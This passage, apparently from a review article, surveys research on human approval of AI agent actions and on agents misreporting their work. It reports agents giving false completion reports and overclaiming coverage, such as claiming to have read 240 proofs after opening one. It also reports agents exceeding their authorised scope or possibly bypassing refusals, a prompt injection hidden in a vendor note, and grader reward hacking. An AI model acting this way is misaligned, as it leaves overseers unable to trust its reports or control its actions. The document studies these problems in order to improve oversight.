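User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information to decide (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script. One user turned off a protection against deletion so the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack with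 a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable.

People chose to make these reports public, mostly on a site where programmers report software faults, so the reports can't show how often agents cause damage or whether users who read every prompt fare better. They do suggest that a missing review is a more common problem than a misleading prompt, and the two problems need different remedies.

### Four approval screens

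Better approval prompts should help the people who still read them. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, which lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both permitted, and the file name looks normal. The request is forbidden only because of the raw rows the agent copied into the file several steps earlier.

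*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four approval screens using this example and others like it. Eighty volunteers, 20 assigned to each screen, each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
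| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen shows the user's restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. It also shows in one place that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. Each part of that statement links to the logged events behind it. The screen doesn't show whether sending the file would break the restriction, so the person still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

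Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points in total, with 22.5 points coming from adding information and the rest from organising it. The effect of organisation is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that organisation alone reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Organisation saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log. The best screen took about twice as long as the short description, and people using it still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. It had no advantage over the log when the danger depended on a chain of several intermediate files, as people using either screen approved 7 of 30 such requests.

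All of the screens would probably work less well in real deployments. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so participants had every reason to stay alert, and twelve decisions are too few to cause much fatigue. A clerk who sees one bad request in a thousand will expect the next one to be fine. More detailed screens also take longer to review. At 33.2 seconds each, 300 requests a day would take two and three-quarter hours, compared with under an hour and a half for the short description. Nobody will keep that up, so a detailed screen is practical only if the agent asks much less often.

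### Asking less often

Asking reviewers to approve fewer requests can be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five requests with one that sends hundreds. The second guard nominally provides more oversight, but by the three-hundredth request the reviewer is approving everything. The catch rates from Anthropic's testers roughly illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a filter sends the reviewer only a handful of requests and lets a tenth of all dangerous requests through without asking. A fresh reviewer who catches 17% of the rest stops about 15% of all dangerous requests, which is poor but better than the 5% stopped by a tired reviewer who sees everything.

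Agents can ask for approval less often if users can review changes later. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews them together and accepts or discards them. The agent can also inspect the effects of each command and undo its own mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual approval prompts and interrupted the user less. This works because file changes can wait for review. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending the clerk's email or reading a password, still need a decision beforehand.

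Detailed rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decisions to a model, according to Salerno and colleagues' summary of an experiment by Yan. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the run, and they approved most of the actions that went too far.

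### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current designs for human oversight make people worse at overseeing. It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine handles, the less its operator practises the task and follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared when a rare emergency requires them to take over. If an agent reconciles the invoices every month for two years, the clerk may no longer notice when a total is too low.

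According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents make this worse because one person has to do several jobs. The user wants the work finished but must also judge whether each step is safe, follow a plan that keeps changing, and foresee its consequences. Approvals from tired reviewers could also distort training. If developers treat these approvals as a sign of success, they will reward agents for writing confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next reviewer less careful.

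The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, people who write essays with AI, and developers' accounts of their own experience. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits the claim that attention fades within a session. It doesn't show that people lose skill over months, which is the more serious part of the argument and would take a long study to test. The difference matters because a break can restore attention, but regaining a lost skill takes practice.

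Mitchell and colleagues recommend measures against both. The approval screen can make reviewers think before they see the agent's verdict, and prompt them to state what assumption their approval rests on. Organisations can also rotate reviewers, limit the length of sessions, have people regularly do the task without AI, and give the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise an act whose effects may be hard to reverse. They agree that better explanations and logs help, but doubt that any screen can make up for sessions that are too long or targets that reward speed. Their doubt seems right, and the four-screen study partly supports it, since even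 the best screen left many errors. They also acknowledge that people tend to dislike systems that make them think harder, and Zhong and colleagues' reports suggest that users who dislike prompts turn them off.

### The case for automated approval

If people approve nearly everything, a classifier that reads every request may be the safer choice, because it doesn't tire and can apply the same standard each time. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode, which uses such a classifier, detected the mismatch and blocked the attempt. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps.

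The argument against leaving approval to a classifier is that it can't know what the user wants if the user never said it. Wang, Li and Tian found in April 2026 that 15 of 21 agent systems in use asked people for approval during a run, and they took this as a sign that companies had learned not to leave the decision to a model. Claude Code's new default weakens that evidence, but their point about missing information still holds, because no model, however capable, can know about a restriction the user never stated.

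Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

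An approval record that states the authorised scope would help the classifier too. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automated checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches, and found that the checkers performed better when the scope was stated explicitly. If the clerk's request included the line "do not edit supplier records", both a person and a classifier could check D-9's action against it.

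The evidence favours letting software decide routine requests and asking people only about the few where an error would be serious or the user's wishes are unclear. Hossain and colleagues propose a similar division. Their monitor returns "unknown" rather than "violation" when its record of a file's history is incomplete, so a person could decide the unknown cases with the missing evidence listed on the screen.

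For some decisions, neither a classifier nor an attentive clerk is enough. Both could check the new bank details for supplier 418 and find that they match the invoice, because the forger put those details on it. The screen for approving that change should show the old and new details side by side, with the document the new ones came from. It should also include a question about whether anyone has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

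### After the decision

The person who approved an action should be able to see what happened next. For the email, this means when it was sent, which version was sent, and confirmation that it matched the draft. For a database change, it means the old value and a way to restore it, or a plain warning that it can't be restored. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of practitioners wanted a lasting record of this sort, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed.

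People also need to see what an agent does after they refuse an action. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who had refused several requests while debugging with an agent. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or bypassed the refusal. Agents are often supposed to look for another way to do the task. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually tries something safer, and the harness returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

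"Deny" should therefore offer a choice between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. If the clerk refuses to let D-9 change supplier 418's details through the database tool, D-9 shouldn't be free to make the same change through the supplier website. The record should show what the agent did after each refusal, so that someone can check whether it complied.

### How to tell whether approval is real

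Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from the AI benchmarking group MLCommons and others, propose that human approval should count only if the logs show that it is substantive. Reviewers should take time over requests, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. An operator could calculate most of this from approval records like the clerk's:

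| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time from request to decision | Two seconds for a page of text | The reviewer already knew the draft |
| Change in that time | Decisions get faster while the requests get more complex | The reviewer has learned where to look |
| Share of requests rejected or edited | Near zero for months | The agent makes few mistakes |
| Requests for more evidence | None, even for large payments | The screen already shows enough |
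| Planted errors caught | Most of them go through | The planted errors were unrealistic |

The time to a decision is better measured from when the reviewer opens the request than from when it arrives, because a long delay may mean only that the reviewer was away from the desk. The email waited more than eight minutes for the clerk, who may have spent five seconds reading it.

Planted errors are the most direct test, since the operator knows the right answer. The harness shows the reviewer a request with a serious error, such as an email with last month's totals, and intercepts it if the reviewer approves. But a reviewer who catches 3 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so the results are more useful for evaluating a team or a screen than one person. Frequent tests would also lead reviewers to expect errors more often than they really occur, as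 in the four-screen study.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several of these measures but warn that they are a form of workplace surveillance, which a manager could use to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed can wait ten seconds before they click, and reviewers with a quota of rejections can reject harmless actions. The operator should therefore use the numbers mainly to change the workload, the screen or the length of shifts, and tell reviewers so in advance.

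If people still approve actions by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would reclassify the agent as one that runs by itself and occasionally asks for help, even if its settings require a person to approve every important action. The operator would then need controls suited to that kind of agent, such as spending limits, reversible changes and tools that it can't misuse. Hsu and colleagues add that an agent with no human approval but a well-tested way of stopping safely may be less dangerous than one that relies on a person who has stopped reading what they approve.

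## How often do agents misreport their own work?

After the October email went out, the agent told the clerk that the invoices were reconciled, although nine were not. Researchers have started to measure how often agents make misreports like this one, and their figures range from about 15% to over 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they count as a misreport and which denominator they use.

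### Overclaims, omissions, false completions and honest errors

| Label | What the agent might report | Why the label fits |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaim | "I read all 212 invoices" | The agent's own trace contains amounts from only 203 |
| Omission | "I matched 203 invoices to payments" | This is true, but the report leaves out the nine unread files |
| False completion | "The October invoices are reconciled" | The accounts show nine invoices that nobody has matched |
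| Honest error | "The invoices total £48,200" | A tool misread one scan, and the agent correctly added up the amounts it received |

The labels can overlap. The agent's actual message to the clerk was a false completion, and it was also an overclaim because the trace held both numbers. An agent can also overclaim about finished work, for instance by reporting that it double-checked correct totals when it never looked at them again.

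Someone chooses a label by comparing the agent's report with a record, without considering the agent's motives. This is true even for an honest error, where "honest" means only that the report agrees with the information the agent had.

It is hard to establish why an agent misreports its work. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in a physical or simulated space, describes agents that reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the success report as a default way to end the task, and the test couldn't distinguish the two. Anthropic reports in its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model) that its monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, but that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. A false report misleads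 its reader whatever the cause, but the people who train the agent need to know the cause because the remedy may differ.

### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents long but feasible jobs and checked whether they described the extent of their work accurately. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks:

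- audit the security of a billing service (100 files)
- review the settings of a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files)
- decide whether a payments program is ready for release (221 files)
- vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- turn a software team's backlog into a work plan (519 documents)

Each agent had to write a one-page brief and state how it had scoped its review. The tools worked, the prompts contained no pressure to cheat, and the files for each task fit within the context window of each of the eight proprietary models. Those eight ran in their makers' own harnesses, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Every model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

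To measure coverage, the software found the lines of text that appear in only one file. It counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a tool call by the main agent or a subagent. The file's name alone didn't count. When a run left files untouched, a language model compared the agent's final message and report with the list of those files, and classified whether the agent had disclosed the gap, left it out, or claimed a full review.

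| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
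| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
| All models | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80.4% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it either falsely claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Of the 988 reviews that disclosed no unread files, only 366 (37%) came from runs in which the agent had touched every file.

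Some of the false claims were extreme. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one file out of 240 and reported that it had read all 240 "in full". Other reports misled more subtly, by omission. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments program, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. The agents could always have reported their work honestly. After reading 74 proofs line by line, Claude Opus 5 described the unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

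The coverage measure is lenient, and a stricter one would have found more overclaims. An agent whose only search returned one distinctive line from each of 100 files would count as having touched them all. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one proof review that touched every file, GPT-5.6-sol had seen 57% of the lines but reported that it had read all 240 proofs.

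Other design choices probably raised the rates. Smaller, simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so Smyth and colleagues built larger ones and spread the evidence across many files. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The rates therefore apply to demanding reviews, and an agent asked to check three files may misreport its work much less often.

Readers may also disagree about whether the omissions count as misreporting. A human expert writing a one-page security brief might reasonably search the code instead of reading all of it, and might not think to mention this. The omissions are harder to excuse here because the agents had been asked to state their scope. Even without them, reports with explicit false claims make up 52.8% of incomplete reviews and 35.9% of all runs. The model that sorted the reports gave the same verdict all eight times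 in 91.1% of cases, so its verdicts are consistent, though they could still be wrong.

### Delegation and missed defects

In those runs, agents could decide whether to start subagents. Smyth and colleagues then did 1,200 more runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the other half.

| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
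| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reviews, out of 600 | 276 | 183 |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. That is right for the reviews that stayed incomplete, where the number of honest admissions fell from 66 to 12. But users are better off overall, because the total number of misleading reviews, calculated here from the published rates, fell by a third. The incomplete reviews produced with and without subagents may also differ, since the gaps that remained with subagents were probably smaller and easier to overlook.

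An agent that skips files can miss serious problems. The planted defects included a service that stored and returned full card numbers and a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, and those that didn't mention the files they had skipped missed 42.0%. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4%.

Agents that admitted gaps in their reading missed the most defects, 76.8%, so making a false claim doesn't itself cause an agent to miss defects. Detection depends on whether the agent read the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The mix of tasks also contributed to the high miss rate among agents that admitted gaps, because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. A false claim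 causes harm afterwards because it gives the user no reason to look at the files the agent skipped.

An agent can also misreport a file it has read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model one flawed proof on its own, it sometimes restated the bad step in its correct textbook form, certified the proof, and reported that it had checked every line. They suggest the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one it was given.

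### Work reports from real coding sessions

Benchmarks use invented tasks, but Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports from real work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They took one report from each of several hundred randomly chosen sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to make public, and compared each report's claims with the trace up to that point. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

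"Unfaithful" is broader than "overclaim". It covers both claims that the records contradict and claims that go further than the records support, some of which may be true. In one session, the agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line giving the number of files checked, then reported "All clean". That line showed that the check had run but not whether it had found errors. However, Yang and colleagues left claims they couldn't settle out of the unfaithful count, so the 37% omits some misreports.

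The taxonomy is based on a different sample, 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but had sent them to the wrong copy of the project |
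| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when it had grown to 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent explained that a tool prints no "done" message in trial runs, although the user had a trial run that printed one |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was part of a set of changes that had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed |

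In each example, the agent did some real work. The agent in the first row wrote the changes and passed the tests, so a reader who checks for signs of effort will tend to believe the report.

An admission is weak evidence by itself, because agents give way under pressure. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) documents agents that damaged correct work after a false accusation. Yang and colleagues therefore checked each admission against the records and set aside 56 claims that the records couldn't settle. Their sample is still biased because it contains only misreports that a user noticed, so the shares may not hold for those that nobody caught.

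Correcting a misreport took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of agent activity, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few long repairs pulled up the averages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages about these problems, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions, although some of this was surely about the broken software rather than the misreport.

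Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that gives a language model (GPT-6 Astra) the report, the earlier trace and a set of checks based on the taxonomy. They compared it with the same model given only the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
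| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

The F1 score combines the two kinds of accuracy in the first two rows, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. Macro-F1 slightly overstates how well the detector identifies unfaithful claims, because faithful claims are easier to classify. The published scores imply that about 480 of the 2,356 test claims were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed about 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms. In one false alarm, it flagged a claim because nobody had confirmed the existence of a file that the installation command normally creates.

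These results are good, but the test favoured the detector. Yang and colleagues wrote the taxonomy, built the detector and labelled the claims, so the detector may share their mistakes. They also left out claims whose truth they couldn't settle, which a detector in daily use would have to handle.

### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. It found 16,118, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported its own work. In a typical misreport, the developer asked for a full check that a task was finished and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, but the developer's next message contained a database error about a missing column.

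The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports. It comes to about 3,600 episodes, or one for every five or six sessions, though some sessions had several. The method undercounts misreporting because developers who believe a false report have no reason to object, and those who fix the problem without commenting leave no complaint in the log.

Tang and colleagues report that misreporting makes up a growing share of complaints while the overall rate of complaints falls. This is limited evidence that the problem is getting worse, because a larger share of a smaller total needn't mean more misreports. The increase also wasn't statistically significant in either group when they analyzed agents in code editors and agents on the command line separately. Misreporting is more common in command-line sessions (26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in code editors), and the later months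 contain more of those sessions, so the changing mix could explain part of the trend.

Most of the damage was to people's time and trust. Across all kinds of complaint, 90.5% of episodes caused no harm to the software or its surroundings. But agents corrected themselves without prompting in only 3% of the cases where a resolution was visible in the log.

### Short summaries and abandoned plans

A report can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final reports with 355,942 tool calls in 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

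A summary should be shorter than the log, and with a median of 59 actions to four claims, the reports had to leave out most actions. They left out only about 1.6 percentage points more actions when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a short report is a weak sign that something went wrong.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. They sorted every planned step, action and claim into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. For two sequences, the longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest series of steps that occurs in both in the same order. With plan P, log L and report R, and |P| for the number of steps in the plan, they define:

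- **Divergence** = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|
- **Repair** = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and stops, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Two of the three planned steps occur in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Both reported steps occur in the plan but only one occurs in the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive repair value means the report resembles the plan more than the work.

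The median repair score was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to follow the log when agents did exactly what they had planned, but shifted towards the plan when agents abandoned it.

The pattern is plausible, but the measurement is coarse. A typical report has four claims, so the score can take only a few values. The divergence and repair formulas also use the same log, so a log with few kinds of action tends to raise both. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed the result, but that doesn't rule out an effect from the shared log.

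In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's paper, a language model judged 35.3% of the claims in these reports to be unsupported. This figure is not comparable to Yang and colleagues' 37%, which is a share of reports rather than claims. The model's verdict also matched a human check in only 56% of 99 cases, usually because the model was too lenient towards the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rightly draw no conclusion from the 35.3% figure. The human check did find clear examples of unsupported claims, including a report that all tests had passed in a session where the agent had run none.

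### Other kinds of work

Some benchmarks measure false completion directly, by checking the outcome of a task after the agent has claimed success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents that explicitly signal when they finish claimed success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents control robots, the figure was 82.1% for Claude Code and 70.9% for Codex. *CodeActionBench* (2026), another robot test, found much lower rates, from 15.0% to 34.2% across three agents.

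| Source | The rate is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | File reviews with unread files | 80.4% misleading |
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled work reports | 37.2% with an unfaithful claim |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes of developer pushback | 22.6% about misreporting |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | Failed app tasks | 75.8% claimed as successes |
| *RUIBench* | Failed robot tasks | 70.9% and 82.1% claimed as successes |
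| *CodeActionBench* | Failed robot tasks | 15.0% to 34.2% claimed as successes |

The rate of false success claims among failed tasks is a poor measure of how often users will see a false report. An agent that fails one task in a hundred and claims success on that task would have a rate of 100%. Operators need to know what share of all reports are misleading, which is 37% in Yang and colleagues' sample and 54.6% in OverclaimBench.

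Neither figure transfers easily to the clerk's office, because most of this research covers coding and file review. The AppWorld tasks are probably the closest to reconciling invoices. The three studies of real sessions all use SWE-chat, where Claude Code accounts for 83% of sessions, and Yang and colleagues built their taxonomy from episodes that Tang and colleagues had already identified. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each study had covered different users and products.

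### Developers' own figures

Studies can lag behind the models in use. OverclaimBench tested Claude Fable 5, but by 9 November Anthropic had already replaced that model's successor, Fable 5.1, with Fable 5.2. Developers' own figures are sometimes more recent, and they suggest improvement. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, the system card for Fable 5 reports dishonest summaries of coding work at a rate of 4.6%, down from 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. *Section 4a*, a set of third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, likewise lists "dramatic reductions" in misleading claims about the model's own actions.

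However, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. Both numbers can be right because they come from different tasks. An agent may describe a code change accurately but exaggerate how much of a large folder it read, so a low rate on a developer's test is good evidence only about similar tasks.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding, according to Smyth and colleagues. For the newest Claude models, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the communication clearer, which doesn't mean it was more accurate. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still has sections on turns that end before the work is done and on final reports. Operators who want a current rate of misreporting will have to measure it by comparing a sample of their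 agent's reports with the corresponding traces.

### Why do agents misreport?

Most researchers suspect that training causes agents to misreport their work. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement, in which a grader scores each attempt and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If the grader can't tell finished work from a confident report of finished work, an agent can earn the same reward with less effort by falsely claiming to have finished. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two agents that tried to deliver audio clips by a route they had no permission to use. The tool rejected both attempts. One agent admitted that its attempt had failed, while the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later completed the delivery properly and received full reward, because the grader checked only the final state.

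Smyth and colleagues describe another way training could go wrong. If the training tasks are so easy that agents always do the work they report, graders never see a false report. The agent could learn either to finish the work or to claim to have finished it, and nobody would notice which it had learned until it was given a long and tedious job.

Decent indirect evidence supports the training explanation. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that language models acting as judges treat confident closing words as a sign of success, so a grader of that kind would reward them. The errors are also mostly false claims of success, whereas plain misjudgement should produce a more even mix. In *CodeActionBench*, the published rates imply that agents claimed success after 27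 of 99 failures but claimed failure after only 2 of 126 successes.

None of this is a test, which would require training two otherwise identical models with different graders and comparing their reports. Some evidence also fits the explanation poorly. If agents bluff because the work is laborious, they should bluff most on hard tasks, but *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that false success was more common on easy ones, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. OpenAI also reported reducing o3's false claims by rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks, yet the later GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. The extra training may have helped on impossible tasks without carrying over to tedious ones.

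Agents may also misreport because they don't look again before they finish. In *RUIBench*, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims, and Codex 92.1%, without observing the scene again. But a separate model could recognise most of the false claims (70.2% and 80.9%, respectively) from the last images the agent had received, so more information wouldn't necessarily have helped.

Unchecked claims from subagents are a third possible source of false reports. As Smyth and colleagues point out, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In the delegation experiment, incomplete reviews were more often misleading when subagents had done part of the reading. This is consistent with relayed claims being a source, but the experiment didn't trace individual false claims back to a subagent. Relayed claims can't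 be the main cause in OverclaimBench, because Opus 5 and the GPT models made many false claims in the main test without using subagents.

Lost context explained the deletion of Summer Yue's emails, but it has the least support as an explanation for misreporting. An agent whose harness has replaced the record of its early work with a summary might, by mistake, report steps it never took. But the Sonnet 5 agent that opened one proof out of 240 had hardly any history to lose. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of all their episodes to lost context, although the model that assigned the causes matched human experts 72% of the time. For almost half of the misreporting episodes, the model could not assign a cause because the chat logs showed that the report was wrong but not why the agent wrote it.

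## How can a claim of completion be checked?

The clerk had only the agent's word that the October invoices were reconciled, and asking the agent to check again might not have helped. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 tasks that an agent running the Kimi K3 model had failed. The agent wrote a final report on 35 of them, and in all 35 it stated that it had verified every requirement. In three cases it had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something other than its own work, such as a bug in its test. The harness never gave the agent the real success criteria, so the agent had to invent its own and produce the evidence that it had met them.

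It makes sense for an agent's work to be certified by someone other than the agent, just as companies have one employee pay the bills and another sign off the accounts. A customer-service benchmark in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* gives some support for this. False claims of success made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, where only the agent could act on the records. They made up 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. But telecom was the only domain with an independent check, and it had 15 false claims, so something else about telecom tasks may explain the gap.

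### A completion contract, step by step

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) presents a working system that applies the rule through a "completion contract". In the main example, an agent copies a file to another storage site, using a service where some delay is normal before a copy arrives.

1. Before the agent starts, an operator fills in a template. It contains a condition that a program can test (the file at site B has the expected number of bytes), a start time, a deadline, the party responsible and a plan for recovery.
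2. The agent receives the request to copy the file and confirm that it arrived. It has no part in writing the condition.
3. A separate program, the verifier, reads the byte count at site B every three seconds until the deadline. It runs outside the agent's session, can't change anything in the service and never shows the agent its readings. The agent's report doesn't count as evidence.
4. The verifier returns a verdict of fulfilled, violated or not determined.
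5. If the verdict is "fulfilled", the system releases the agent's report to the user. Otherwise it holds the report back and tries to recover.

The verdict is "fulfilled" if the verifier read the state by the deadline and found the condition met. It is "violated" if the verifier could read the state but didn't see the condition met in time, and "not determined" if it couldn't read enough to decide. A failed reading never counts as success. If the file arrives late, the first verdict stays "violated", although the late arrival can still complete the recovery.

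How the system recovers depends on what went wrong. Some agents gave a site's everyday name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the request and raised no alarm, but no file moved. The verifier found no valid request for site B, so the system called the agent again with the correct identifier. If an agent has made a valid request in time but the file hasn't arrived, the system waits and checks again. It tries at most three rounds within about two minutes, then ends the task as "unverified".

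A contract for the October job could require every file in the folder to have an amount in the accounts, and the total in the email to equal the sum of those amounts. At the deadline the verifier would find 203 amounts for 212 files, return "violated" and hold back the agent's report.

### Five ways to decide that a task is done

Orzechowski and colleagues tested seven models on two tasks: copying a file to a named site and deleting a file from every site. Each model did each task eight times, for a total of 56 runs per task. Each run had a 30-second deadline. In another 56 copying runs, they delayed traffic to the target site by 35 seconds, so no copy could arrive in time even though every call succeeded and the service looked healthy.

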